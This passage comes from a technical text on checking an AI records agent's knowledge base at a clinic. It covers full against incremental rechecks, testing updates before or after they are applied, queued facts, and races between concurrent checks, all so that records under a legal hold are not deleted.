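Comparing versions of a policy can't reveal a mistake that both versions contain, or a prohibition that is lost when only a new fact is added. Gheorghiu criticizes existing tools for requiring a new analysis every time a policy is extended, but robust properties don't need to be reanalyzed.

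### Full and partial rechecks

A full proof takes more computation than a partial check, but it does not depend on earlier results. Partial checks carry old errors forward. Truth maintenance may keep one answer set and miss another, and an incremental test may miss a violation that was already there. The clinic could run partial checks as facts arrive and a full proof every night, including a check that an answer set exists. If the results differ, a partial check missed something during the day.

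A system could also wait until the agent wants to delete a file and then evaluate the rules for that file against all the current facts, much as FORGE does before each action. An agent that learns thousands of facts a day may delete only a few files, so this option could require the least computation. But a wrong entry about a record under a hold may go unnoticed for months, and by then the person who made it may not remember why.

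### While the check is running

Databases have often applied an update first, then checked it and undone it if the check failed. Martinenghi (2013), in *On the difference between checking integrity constraints before or after updates*, compares this with testing the update beforehand, which leaves nothing to undo. Testing beforehand is much better for the clinic, because a database can remove the entry duplicate(r1) but can't bring back a file that the agent deleted while the entry was there.

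The engineer can't assume that a test written to run before a change will also work after it, or the reverse. Martinenghi gives an extreme example, adapted here to the clinic, in which a constraint forbids storing exempt(r1). A technically valid test before adding exempt(r1) checks whether it is already stored and rejects the addition if it isn't. Because the constraint held until now, exempt(r1) is not stored, so the test always rejects the addition, as it should. Run after the addition, the same test finds exempt(r1) and wrongly passes. For ordinary additions and deletions of facts, a test gives the same verdict before and after the change if its designer did not rely on the old state being correct.

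Testing new facts before accepting them means keeping them in a queue. If hold(r1) is still in the queue, an agent that acts only on checked facts may delete a record that a court has just told the clinic to keep. The agent should therefore delete a file only if the deletion is allowed no matter which of the waiting facts the clinic accepts. To check this, an engineer can treat the queue as a short list of addable facts and use the query with free choices. If that takes too long, the agent can postpone every deletion that the waiting facts might affect and continue with the rest.

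Two checks that run at the same time can also each miss a violation. Suppose duplicate(r1) and hold(r1) arrive together. The check on the first finds no hold in the knowledge base, and the check on the second finds no duplicate, so both pass. Once the agent has stored both facts, r1 is under a hold but has lost its protection. The clinic has to check and store such facts one at a time, or check them together as a single update.

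The agent can keep fetching records for doctors and registering new patients during rechecking. If a check exceeds its time limit, the agent should leave the file alone and pass the case to a clerk.
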